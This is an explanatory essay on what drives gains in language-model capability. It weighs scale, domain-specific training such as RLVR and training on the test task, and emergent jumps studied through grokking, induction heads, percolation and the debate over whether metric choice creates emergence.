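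One of their experiments used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The researchers encoded 100 ordinary sentences with each of the 25 possible shifts, told GPT-4 which shift they had used and showed it an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences correctly for a shift of 1 and 76% for a shift of 3, but only 2% for a shift of 2. Difficulty can't explain these differences, but how often each shift appears in web text can. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in a large sample of that text, 3 because Julius Caesar used it and 13 because of a convention on message boards. GPT-4 got at least half the sentences right for each of these and under 3% for every other shift. Its accuracy didn't follow frequency exactly, since 13 is by far the most common of the three and GPT-4 did better on the other two.

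The answer mattered as well. When the hidden message was a likely sentence, GPT-4 decoded it 51% of the time. When it was an unlikely string of words, accuracy fell to 13%. Bayes' rule gives a simple way to understand this:

P(answer | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | answer) × P(answer)

As an invented example, suppose a model's unreliable decoding favours the correct sentence over a more ordinary one by 20 to 1, but the ordinary sentence is 100 times as common. Combining the two makes the ordinary sentence 5 times as likely as the correct one. GPT-4's mistakes could arise this way. For example, it decoded a sentence about something not being planned from the beginning as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

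The scale camp can use the same formula to reply. If a model decodes reliably, the evidence for the right answer outweighs any difference in frequency, and McCoy and colleagues themselves expected the pattern only where models still make mistakes. The older GPT-3.5 had scored 21% on a shift of 13 and zero on all the others, so the later model could at least decode more shifts. Getting models to write out their steps helped further, though *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes the results on ciphers as still far from perfect. OpenAI's o1, which was trained for reasoning, did much better again, but *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that it was still more accurate when the answer was probable text.

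These experiments show that exposure in training affects what a model can do. They are weaker evidence about the effect of deliberately training for a domain, because OpenAI is unlikely to have planned its training around Caesar's cipher.

### Training on the test task

Developers sometimes prepare models for the kind of question on a benchmark without using the benchmark's own questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and do not regard it as cheating. A developer might add question-and-answer text to the pretraining data, or try several mixes of data and keep the one that gives the best benchmark scores. Technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023.

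The researchers compared 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. They fitted this formula to the scores on MMLU and on GSM8K:

A = α × max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute and r is the score from guessing. A model only guesses below the compute level set by cₑ, and its accuracy rises with slope α above that level. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. This advantage was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, which looks like impressive progress in methods.

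The adjustment was to fine-tune every model on the same data before testing it. The data for MMLU were about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and the data for GSM8K were about 600,000 mathematics examples. Older models improved a great deal, including double-digit gains for some that had scored no better than guessing, while newer models improved little. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

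Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then tried to reproduce this advantage by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the task data. The copies outperformed the untouched originals by about as much as the newer models had, and the lead disappeared once both groups had the full preparation.

| Comparison | Test | Gap before adjustment (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
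| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned and original older models | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuned and original older models | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |

Memorised test questions did not easily explain the MMLU result. The researchers also tested two benchmarks on which newer models had no advantage, HellaSwag and ARC Challenge (a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI). These tests normally score a model by which answer it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the text. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as MMLU does, newer models were ahead by 11 to 12 points. When they scored MMLU by the probability of each continuation, newer models lost their advantage. Newer models had mostly become better at answering multiple-choice questions, and did not necessarily know more.

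Knowledge can also be tied to the format of a question. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when, during training, a model became able to retrieve facts in different question formats. Once the model could retrieve a fact in another format, it could also retrieve it in multiple-choice questions by the expected point in training for 72% of the facts tested, but in sentence completion for only 32%.

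Task training also let much smaller models show an ability that had seemed to emerge only in large ones. Without it, the older models scored no better than chance on MMLU until pretraining compute reached about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Fine-tuning on 6,400 examples in the same format lowered that threshold to 5.6 × 10²¹, and fine-tuning on 64,000 lowered it to 5.6 × 10²⁰, a reduction of about 23 times. A straight-line fit against the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 95% afterwards.

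This is probably the best controlled evidence for the domain account, but a supporter of scale could also cite it. After the adjustment, the formula accounts for about 99% of the variation in MMLU scores and 96% on GSM8K, and compute is the only difference between models that still matters much in it. On this reading, a model's ability depends on compute, and task data affected how much of that ability the test revealed. This fits MMLU well but is less secure for GSM8K, where fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics examples may teach a model new mathematics and not just the format. If so, equal scores after the adjustment would show that older models could learn the missing skill with little extra training, but not that the newer models had lacked it before.

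### How developers choose tasks for RLVR

The models in that comparison learned from a fixed body of text. With RLVR, developers choose what a model practices far more directly. To make a model better at fixing software, for example, they can take a program with a known bug, hide the fix, and keep the tests that a correct fix must pass. The same method works for any office task that creates or changes a file in a way that a program can check.

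A task also has to be of the right difficulty. In GRPO, a common method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model makes a group of attempts at each task and training compares them with one another:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts succeed and each success earns 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so training makes the successful approaches more likely. If all eight succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore look for tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and need harder ones as it improves. This keeps practice in the chosen domain near the limit of the model's ability, which is a good reason to expect fast gains there.

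Supporters of scale can argue that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works in domains where pretraining has already produced a model that succeeds often enough to learn from, and that a better base model makes more domains trainable. A base model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 0.8% chance of at least one success in a group of eight attempts. If it succeeds once in ten attempts, the chance is 57%.

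*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks built for one domain, the work agents do by typing commands into a computer's terminal. The researchers compared each task's instructions with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This is a sensible check for leaked questions, but it isn't meant to prevent training on the test task and doesn't do so. One of the benchmarks, Terminal-Bench, tests the same kind of work that the training set teaches. A clean result would rule out copying but wouldn't show how far the improvement extends beyond terminals.

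### Altered tests

If a model has learned a narrow version of a task, a small change to the task should lower its accuracy. Two experiments from 2024 made this argument popular. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some families of models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time lost very little. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned GSM8K questions into templates and varied the names and numbers. Accuracy fell when only the numbers changed, and fell much further when they added an irrelevant remark, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. The largest drop from adding such remarks was about 65 points, and o1-preview dropped 17.5.

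Reasoning models did better on such tests, but their scores still fell. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang and colleagues (2025) altered hard competition problems just enough that the original method no longer worked, and o1-mini's score dropped by about 16 points. A drop that large suggests that the model sometimes mistook an altered problem for a familiar one and applied the usual method. But it still solved most of the altered problems, which would be very hard to do from memorised solutions.

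Those models are now old, and school word problems are too easy to reveal much about their successors. The unseen games of ARC-AGI-3 are a harder test of the same weakness, and the best 2026 models nearly always solve them when the harness preserves their reasoning. The newest evidence in mathematics goes well beyond altered questions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem, as OpenAI notes, and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. No training set contained those proofs, so models can do more than repeat solutions they have seen. These results are still consistent with the broader domain account, because mathematics is where developers have had the most checkable practice to offer.

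### What the account predicts

If gains come from domain training, a model should improve most in the domain it was trained on. A laboratory could test this by taking two copies of one base model, giving them equal amounts of RLVR, one in code and the other in chemistry, and testing both in each domain with the same harness. If each copy improved about as much in the other's domain as in its own, that would be strong evidence against this explanation. A modest spillover would not refute it, since some domains, such as programming and mathematics, share a good deal of reasoning.

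If gains come from training for particular domains, tasks that nobody targets should lag behind. Progress on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, has not accelerated, which fits this prediction. Factor analyses count against it because they find that most benchmark scores rise together. Neither finding is decisive without knowing what the developers trained on. A sharp rise in a domain before anyone had built training tasks for it would be much stronger evidence against the account. ARC-AGI-3 may be such a case, if OpenAI and Anthropic did not train on similar games.

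If gains come from training for particular domains, small changes to a task should also lower performance, most of all in models trained on a narrow range of examples. The size of the drop matters, because people also make more mistakes when the wording is unfamiliar. This explanation would lose support if changing a task lowered performance no more in models trained heavily on it than in equally skilled models with little training on it.

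All of these tests require someone to decide in advance what counts as the same domain. Otherwise, a defender of the domain account can explain any success on a new task by finding something similar in the training data, and any failure by pointing to a difference. With trillions of tokens to search, they will nearly always find something similar. Researchers could avoid this by having people who don't know the models' scores rate how similar each test task is to the training tasks. The domain account predicts that gains will shrink steadily as the tasks become less similar, so gains that stayed the same would count against it.

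## The case that gains come in sudden changes of regime

The case for sudden change rests on abilities that stayed at the level of guessing across successive models and then appeared, whereas scale and domain training could both raise scores gradually. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gathered dozens of examples from earlier experiments. It also supplied the usual definition of an emergent ability, and added that such an ability could not be predicted by extending the performance curve of smaller models.

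"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers as an example. Small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, but the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA made the same jump at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOP.

Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, on which guessing earns 50%. When shown one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even with 175 billion parameters, and neither did Chinchilla. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause and suggested trying a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, without the suggested changes.

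The arithmetic problems come from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tasks, whose creators called such jumps "breakthroughs". At around the same sizes, models also began to unscramble words, answer questions in Persian and turn phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. On dozens of other BIG-bench tasks, even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models scored no better than chance, and Wei and colleagues considered these tasks the best candidates for future jumps.

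Fine-tuning lowered the threshold on MMLU, but it does not always help small models. In one experiment, fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones. Soon afterwards, other researchers got the same benefit in smaller models with a different design.

These examples show that some abilities were missing at one size and present at another, but they are weaker evidence of what happened in between. The two largest PaLM models had 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, and the published points would look the same if accuracy on Word in Context had risen steadily between those sizes. Wei and colleagues also accepted that strict scoring could hide gradual progress.

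### What physicists mean by a phase transition

Wei and colleagues described the pattern as a phase transition. Physicists use this term more narrowly, for changes such as iron losing its magnetism when heated to about 770 °C. Temperature is the control variable, which the experimenter changes. The order parameter measures the internal arrangement that appears or disappears, in this case how far the atoms' magnetic directions agree. The change also has to sharpen as the system grows. In a tiny speck of iron the magnetism fades over a range of temperatures, and the range is narrower in larger pieces. The order parameter changes smoothly in every finite system, so physicists compare systems of several sizes. If the change stays equally gradual however large the system becomes, they call it a crossover instead.

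An election shows why the order parameter matters. Suppose each of 101 people votes yes with probability p. Raising p from 45% to 55% raises the chance of a yes majority from about 16% to 84%. With 10,001 voters, a rise from 49.5% to 50.5% has the same effect. This change gets sharper as the electorate grows, but the sharpness comes entirely from the majority rule, since the voters do not influence one another and the expected share of yes votes rises evenly with p. A benchmark that gives credit only for completely correct answers could have a similar effect.

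A steep benchmark curve only partly meets these requirements. Compute can serve as the control variable, but developers usually increase parameters and data along with it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that the control variable in physics is typically a single quantity. Accuracy is a poor order parameter because it measures the model's answers, not its internal arrangement. Sharpening is the hardest requirement to test because model size is already on the horizontal axis, which leaves no separate size to vary.

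### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small models, with about 400,000 parameters, on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. In their main example, they trained a model on half of all the division problems modulo 97. It answered these almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it showed very little improvement until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become almost perfect. They named this delayed improvement grokking.

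Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. Theirs added numbers modulo 113, and they trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The trained network turns each number into a position on a circle, so that adding two numbers becomes adding two rotations. It does this at five different speeds of rotation, or frequencies. If all five count equally, its score for a possible answer c is

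score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

For 100 + 50, the correct answer is 150 − 113 = 37, and at c = 37 every cosine is 1. With only the first frequency, the wrong answer 45 would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. With all five frequencies, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores only 1.4. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of these frequencies from the network's output raised its loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%.

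They then measured two losses on copies of the network saved during training. The loss using only the five frequencies shows how well the circular method works by itself. The loss on the training problems without those frequencies shows how much the network still relies on memorised answers.

| Training epochs | Loss on unseen problems | Loss with only the five frequencies | Training loss without them |
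|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | High and flat | Begins to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Continues to fall | Levels off |

The network's scores barely changed during the long middle period, but it was gradually replacing memorised answers with the circular method. The scores improved suddenly only when weight decay, a penalty that keeps shrinking the network's parameters, removed what remained of the memorised solution. Grokking is therefore good evidence that a network can reorganise, and that it can do so much more gradually than its scores improve.

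It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or some other restraint on memorising, although Power and colleagues' main example used no weight decay. With more training data, the delay disappeared and the loss fell sharply on seen and unseen problems at the same time. Language models also learn from far more text than they can memorise.

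In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the physicists' requirements to modular addition. Their control variable was the share of possible sums in the training data, their system size was the modulus, and their order parameter was how strongly the network's internal activity was concentrated in its five strongest directions. They did 50 runs for each combination of 13 prime moduli and 10 training shares. As the modulus grew, the order parameter rose more steeply around a common training share of about 39%. They then studied six moduli more closely and estimated the threshold at about 42%.

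Both studies also tested whether the change could be a smooth crossover rather than a phase transition. Near the threshold, runs that differ only in their random starting point vary most in how organised they become. The peak of this variation should keep growing with system size in a phase transition, but level off in a crossover. The studies compared the two patterns using the Akaike information criterion, which balances fit against the number of adjustable constants. A growing power law beat a levelling-off curve by 11.4 points in the first study and 16.8 in the second. By the usual conversion, a difference of 16.8 favours the power law by about 4,400 to 1.

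The smooth alternative could not fit a peak that grows faster and faster at first and levels off later, because its formula, proportional to 1 − e^(−bp) for modulus p, grows more and more slowly from the start. The closer study also had only six sizes to tell the two curves apart. Bi and colleagues describe this as a test against one simple alternative and leave open which kind of transition they found. Their result also concerns how much data a network needs to generalise, not how suddenly it improves during one run.

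Other physical accounts of grokking conflict. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) lists several, some based on the size of the weights and others on different kinds of transition. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a transition across eight model scales, but one of its tasks has only four possible inputs, so the network is trained and tested on the same cases. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) describes its own comparison of sizes as underpowered.

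### Induction heads

An equally abrupt change occurs in language models trained on ordinary text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies in-context learning, the use of earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. Much of it seems to depend on attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier appearance of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. In a story that has already mentioned the Dursleys, it helps the model complete the name after "Durs". This requires another attention head in an earlier layer to label each token with the one before it, so that the induction head can search for a token labelled "Durs".

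To measure in-context learning, the researchers subtracted the loss on the 500th token of a text from the loss on the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. In the same period, induction heads formed and the overall loss curve had a bump.

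Matching dates could be a coincidence, so Olsson and colleagues tested whether changing the architecture would shift the timing of the change. One-layer models cannot form the two-part mechanism, and they never acquired much in-context learning. When the researchers altered the architecture to give every head access to the previous token, one-layer models acquired in-context learning and deeper models acquired it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small, trained attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. This is strong causal evidence for small models. For the largest models, the researchers had only the matching dates, from as few as 15 saved copies, and no removal experiments.

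Later experiments on even simpler networks found the same connection. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a small network went from guessing between two labels to 99.99% accuracy as its induction heads formed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-context Learning* (2025) summarises a network's behaviour with 19 quantities. Three of them made up the induction head, and training only those three produced very similar behaviour.

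A two-part mechanism can appear abruptly even if each part grows smoothly. Suppose its effect is the product of the parts' strengths, a × b. If b is nearly zero, strengthening a barely improves the predictions, so training does little to strengthen it. In an invented example, both parts start at 1% of full strength and grow by 10% per step. The effect is 0.01% of its full size at first, about 1% after 24 steps, 10% after 36 and 94% after 48. Most of the improvement comes in the last 12 steps, even though the growth rate is constant.

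Induction heads form suddenly during training, but this does not explain why a finished model with 540 billion parameters has an ability that one with 62 billion lacks. Every finished model with more than one layer has already been through the change, which happens within about the first 2% of training in large models. In-context learning also ends up at roughly the same level in models of very different sizes.

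### A threshold from percolation

A useful theory of emergence should predict where a threshold will be. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) tried to predict one by training a model on an invented language of 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. The classes determine which words can go together, so a man can be tall and can walk, but a telephone cannot walk. They trained the model on new sentences at every step, which is closer to ordinary pretraining than the repeated problems in grokking experiments.

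The model learned in stages, and after about 100 iterations it was producing grammatical sentences. At about 1,000 it suddenly began to match verbs with suitable subjects and objects, and soon afterwards it improved at unscrambling sentences and at writing sentences from given words. At around 10,000 it began to match descriptions to entities much better. It reached 30% to 35% on this task, whereas memorizing the pairs in its training data could have given it about 15%, or 20% at most.

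To explain the last stage, imagine drawing a link between an entity and a property whenever they appear together in training. If the model has seen walking men, walking lawyers and tall men, a path runs from "lawyer" through "walk" and "man" to "tall". It could infer that lawyers can be tall without ever having read about a tall lawyer. With few links, the words form small separate clusters and most such inferences are impossible. As links accumulate, the clusters join, and above a certain density one cluster contains a large share of all the words. Mathematicians call this process percolation. If links appear at random, the threshold is

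p_c ≈ 1/√(E × K)

Here p_c is the share of possible links present, E is the number of entities and K is the number of properties. With 900 entities and 18,000 properties, the threshold is about 4,000 of the 16.2 million possible links.

Percolation meets the physicists' requirements for a phase transition. The share of links is the control variable, the size of the largest cluster is the order parameter, and the change sharpens as the number of words grows. Percolation also shows that a phase transition can be continuous. Just above the threshold, the largest cluster grows in proportion to how far the share of links exceeds the threshold, so the curve bends upwards without jumping.

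The theory predicts how this bend should move when the language changes. Longer training reveals more links, so the number of iterations needed should rise with √(E × K), and four times as many properties should double it. The model's ability to match descriptions to entities followed this rule, but the delay before it could unscramble descriptive sentences grew with K^1.5, so four times as many properties meant waiting eight times as long. Lubana and colleagues could not explain why. When they doubled the number of entities, the exponent rose from 1.5 to nearly 2. The theory therefore predicted the threshold for learning the structure of the language, but not for a task that uses that structure, which is the kind of task benchmarks mostly test.

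The explanations overlap here, as in the lute example, because more training brought the model to the threshold and the structure of its data determined how much training it needed.

### Two claims of transitions in language models

*Phase-Transitional Scaling*, a 2025 paper, extends the idea to language models in general. It describes 12 abilities with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(s(x − T))

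T is the threshold, s is the sharpness, and x is a control variable such as the logarithm of compute. The paper reports that the sigmoid form held in 47 of 48 comparisons and predicted new results four times as accurately as a power law. Data complexity accounted for 89% of the variation in thresholds.

A good sigmoid fit is weak evidence of a phase transition because a sigmoid is a smooth curve and can rise gradually. The ECI uses the same curve to relate a model's capability to its expected score on any benchmark. If x is the base-10 logarithm of compute and s is 20, the score rises from 10% to 90% when compute increases by a factor of 1.7. If s is 2, the same rise takes about 160 times the compute.

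The power law was also a weak alternative to test against, because a benchmark score has a floor and a ceiling, while a rising power law has no upper limit. A fairer test would compare a sigmoid of fixed width with one that sharpens as the system grows. The paper also reports that curves from different architectures coincide after rescaling, with 94% of the variation explained. Any two sigmoids coincide if each is rescaled by its own threshold and sharpness, so this result is informative only if something other than the curves themselves determines the rescaling. The finding that data complexity helps set the threshold seems more useful, and it doesn't depend on calling the change a phase transition.

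Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, looks for a transition in the relationship between two abilities. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a passage, and TruthfulQA asks questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. For neighbouring sizes in the same family of models, Amin calculates a coupling:

γ = change in TruthfulQA score / change in HellaSwag score

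The study covers 63 base models from 16 families. In most families γ is negative for small models, which become less truthful as they get better at HellaSwag, and positive for large ones, which improve at both. The loss falls smoothly throughout, but Amin describes the change in γ as a sharp transition between regimes.

Yet the formula that Amin fits to the coupling is gradual:

γ(N) = γ₀ × log₁₀(N/N_c)

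N is the number of parameters and N_c is the critical size. If γ₀ were 0.5, the coupling would be −0.15 at half the critical size, zero at the critical size and +0.15 at twice that size. Every doubling adds the same 0.15, so the curve Amin chose passes through zero without a break. The remaining finding is that truthfulness first falls with size and then rises, a U-shaped pattern that Amin acknowledges others had already reported.

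The location of the threshold is also uncertain. For Pythia, the family Amin studied most closely, the estimate is 3.5 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 13.4 billion. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion, so the interval allows for a threshold that no Pythia model reached. The headline correlation of −0.989 between the two scores covers all eight Pythia models, including two well above 3.5 billion. Among other families the threshold ranges from 0.12 to 7 billion, and Phi and Qwen3 have none. Amin presents a pair of OLMo models as independent confirmation of the boundary, but had used OLMo's own scores to set it.

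Amin's measurements inside the models come closer to showing reorganisation. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the internal patterns for reasoning and truthfulness are fairly similar, at 0.725 on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity falls to 0.639 at the output layer, but a wider output layer raises it to 0.805. This suggests a bottleneck near the size where the coupling changes sign. But this model has 16 layers, while the models closest to it in size have 24, so size may not be the only cause.

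### What the explanation predicts

If gains come from sudden changes of regime, thresholds should remain when the scoring rule changes. Du and colleagues found such thresholds in pretraining loss, and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in continuous measures inside small models. If most jumps disappeared when researchers measured the probability of the correct answer, that would count against the explanation. Researchers would also need to train several models of each size with different random seeds, because the seed can determine whether a model acquires an ability.

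Something inside the model should also reorganise at the jump. To test this, a laboratory could save many copies of a model around the jump, identify a mechanism that forms there, and check whether removing it takes away the ability. Induction heads pass this test in small models, but there is no comparable evidence for the benchmark jumps that Wei and colleagues collected. If the mechanism grew steadily while scores stayed flat, as in grokking, only the score would have changed suddenly.

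On this view, forecasts based on models below the threshold should be poor. Grokking seems to contradict this, since the circular method began to improve thousands of epochs before the score did, but Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies to measure only because they had already analysed the finished network, and they could not say in advance when the jump would come. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, offer a method that needs no such analysis. They found that a flat overall score can hide opposite trends on easy and hard questions, and they use those trends to predict when the score will start to rise. If such forecasts regularly succeeded for abilities chosen in advance, the claim that jumps are unpredictable would be wrong, though models could still reorganise at the jump.

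If the change is a phase transition in the stricter sense, it should also become sharper as the system grows. Testing this requires a measure of size separate from the control variable, such as the modulus in modular addition or the number of words in an invented language. If the rise stayed equally broad as the task got larger, it would be a crossover rather than a phase transition, however steep it looked at any one size.

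## Whether the choice of metric creates the jumps

Most of the emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues listed appear on tests that give no credit for partly correct answers. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that such tests can make steady improvement look like a jump. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

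| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Average wrong tokens in ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.223 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five errors in an average answer, but the share of perfect answers only reaches 11%. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one error, and the share goes from 35% to 90%. Someone who saw only the last column might think the model learned the task near the end.

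To connect this to model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that the loss on each token falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N:

p = exp(−(c/N)^a)

accuracy ≈ p^L = exp(−L(c/N)^a)

average number of wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

L is the length of the answer, and c and a are constants. If a = 0.5, a model with 100 times the parameters has a tenth of the loss per token. If p starts at 0.5, it rises to 0.93, and the share of perfect ten-token answers rises from 0.1% to 50%, although every quantity in the formulas changes smoothly.

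The researchers acknowledge that errors are not really independent. Errors that cluster together make the curve less steep. If a model gets half its answers entirely right and the other half entirely wrong, p is 0.5 but accuracy is 50%, not the 0.1% that independent errors would give.

Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, since the model makes only one choice. It gets full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise. With two options, a rise in the correct option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score on that question from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between 1 and that probability, improves only from 0.26 to 0.24. But a benchmark averages over many questions, and the average jumps only if the correct option becomes the most probable on many of them at about the same model size. All-or-nothing scoring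 alone doesn't explain why that would happen.

### GPT-3's arithmetic

In the first of the paper's three tests, four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Accuracy rose sharply with size when the answer was four or five digits long. Schaeffer and colleagues then measured the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the correct answer. On this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

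Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether the small models that scored zero really had zero accuracy. A model with a p = 0.5 chance of getting each token right answers about one ten-token question in a thousand correctly, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test. Raising p to 0.6 makes its true accuracy six times as high, but it still has a 55% chance of scoring zero. A chart would probably show no progress between the two. When the researchers generated more arithmetic questions, every GPT-3 model scored above chance.

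Four model sizes are very few to support a claim of smoothness. The largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so even token accuracy could have jumped between them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also points out that Schaeffer and colleagues gave no error bounds or statistical test for how well their formula fits the data.

A later paper, *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), supports the point about small test sets more strongly. The researchers had each model attempt the same problem up to 100,000 times, stopping after one or two successes, and divided successes by attempts. Small models succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts on tasks where an ordinary test would have given them zero, and the rate rose steadily with model size. The largest model, with 2.4 billion parameters,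 succeeded only 0.26% of the time on Emoji Movie, a BIG-bench task that researchers often cite as emergent. The method doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide small improvements.

### BIG-bench and the vision models

For their second test, Schaeffer and colleagues searched published BIG-bench results for jumps, using an index that divides the full range of a model family's scores by the typical change from one model size to the next. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any jumps. In Wei's hand-labelled list, over 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, multiple-choice accuracy and exact string match. The researchers then took tasks on which the LaMDA models had jumped in multiple-choice accuracy and found that the jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score instead.

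The survey objects to counting a jump only when the index exceeded 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would give an index of only 8.5, though most people would call the last step a jump. This weakens the count of 5 in 39 but not the 92% figure, which relied on Wei's labels. However, the 92% figure means little unless we know how often BIG-bench uses the two metrics. If they accounted for 90% of all its results, it would be unremarkable for them to account for 92% of the jumps. The LaMDA comparison avoids this problem because the task and the models stay the same.

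In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in vision models, where nobody had reported them. The average error of small networks that compress and rebuild photographs fell steadily as the networks got larger. When the researchers instead measured the share of photographs whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got a similar result with models that classify handwritten characters, by giving credit only when a model classified every character in a sequence correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model.

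### What partial credit measures

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei accepted that some jumps become smooth under another metric but argued that they still matter. For example, someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei thought any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary.

Edit distance is an odd measure of arithmetic. The survey gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. If each digit is one token, the answer 2724 needs only one correction, although it is wrong by 7,000. The answer 9699 is wrong by 25 but needs three. A model that added each column correctly but never carried would answer 9614, with two of the four digits right. If a larger model then learned to carry, the edit distance would fall from two to zero, but accuracy would better reflect that the model could now add.

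Schaeffer and colleagues could fairly reply that they used edit distance to find out whether the outputs changed abruptly, and never proposed it as a way to grade arithmetic. But a smooth change in edit distance doesn't settle whether they did, because an average over digits can rise smoothly while one component of the skill appears suddenly.

Continuous scores can also improve when a model gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. One version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to all the options, so lower is better. A model that picks one of four options at random and gives it a probability of 100% averages 1.5. If it gives every option 25% instead, its score halves to 0.75. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses attempts to move the debate from whether a metric is continuous to how its values compare with a relevant baseline,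 which would be 0.75 here.

Wei thought a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict when accuracy would rise, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly objected in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that Schaeffer and colleagues had not explained how to predict which metrics would show a jump, or when. There is now some evidence of the kind Wei wanted. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites experiments in which likelihood-based scores made results on five benchmarks over 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target compute.

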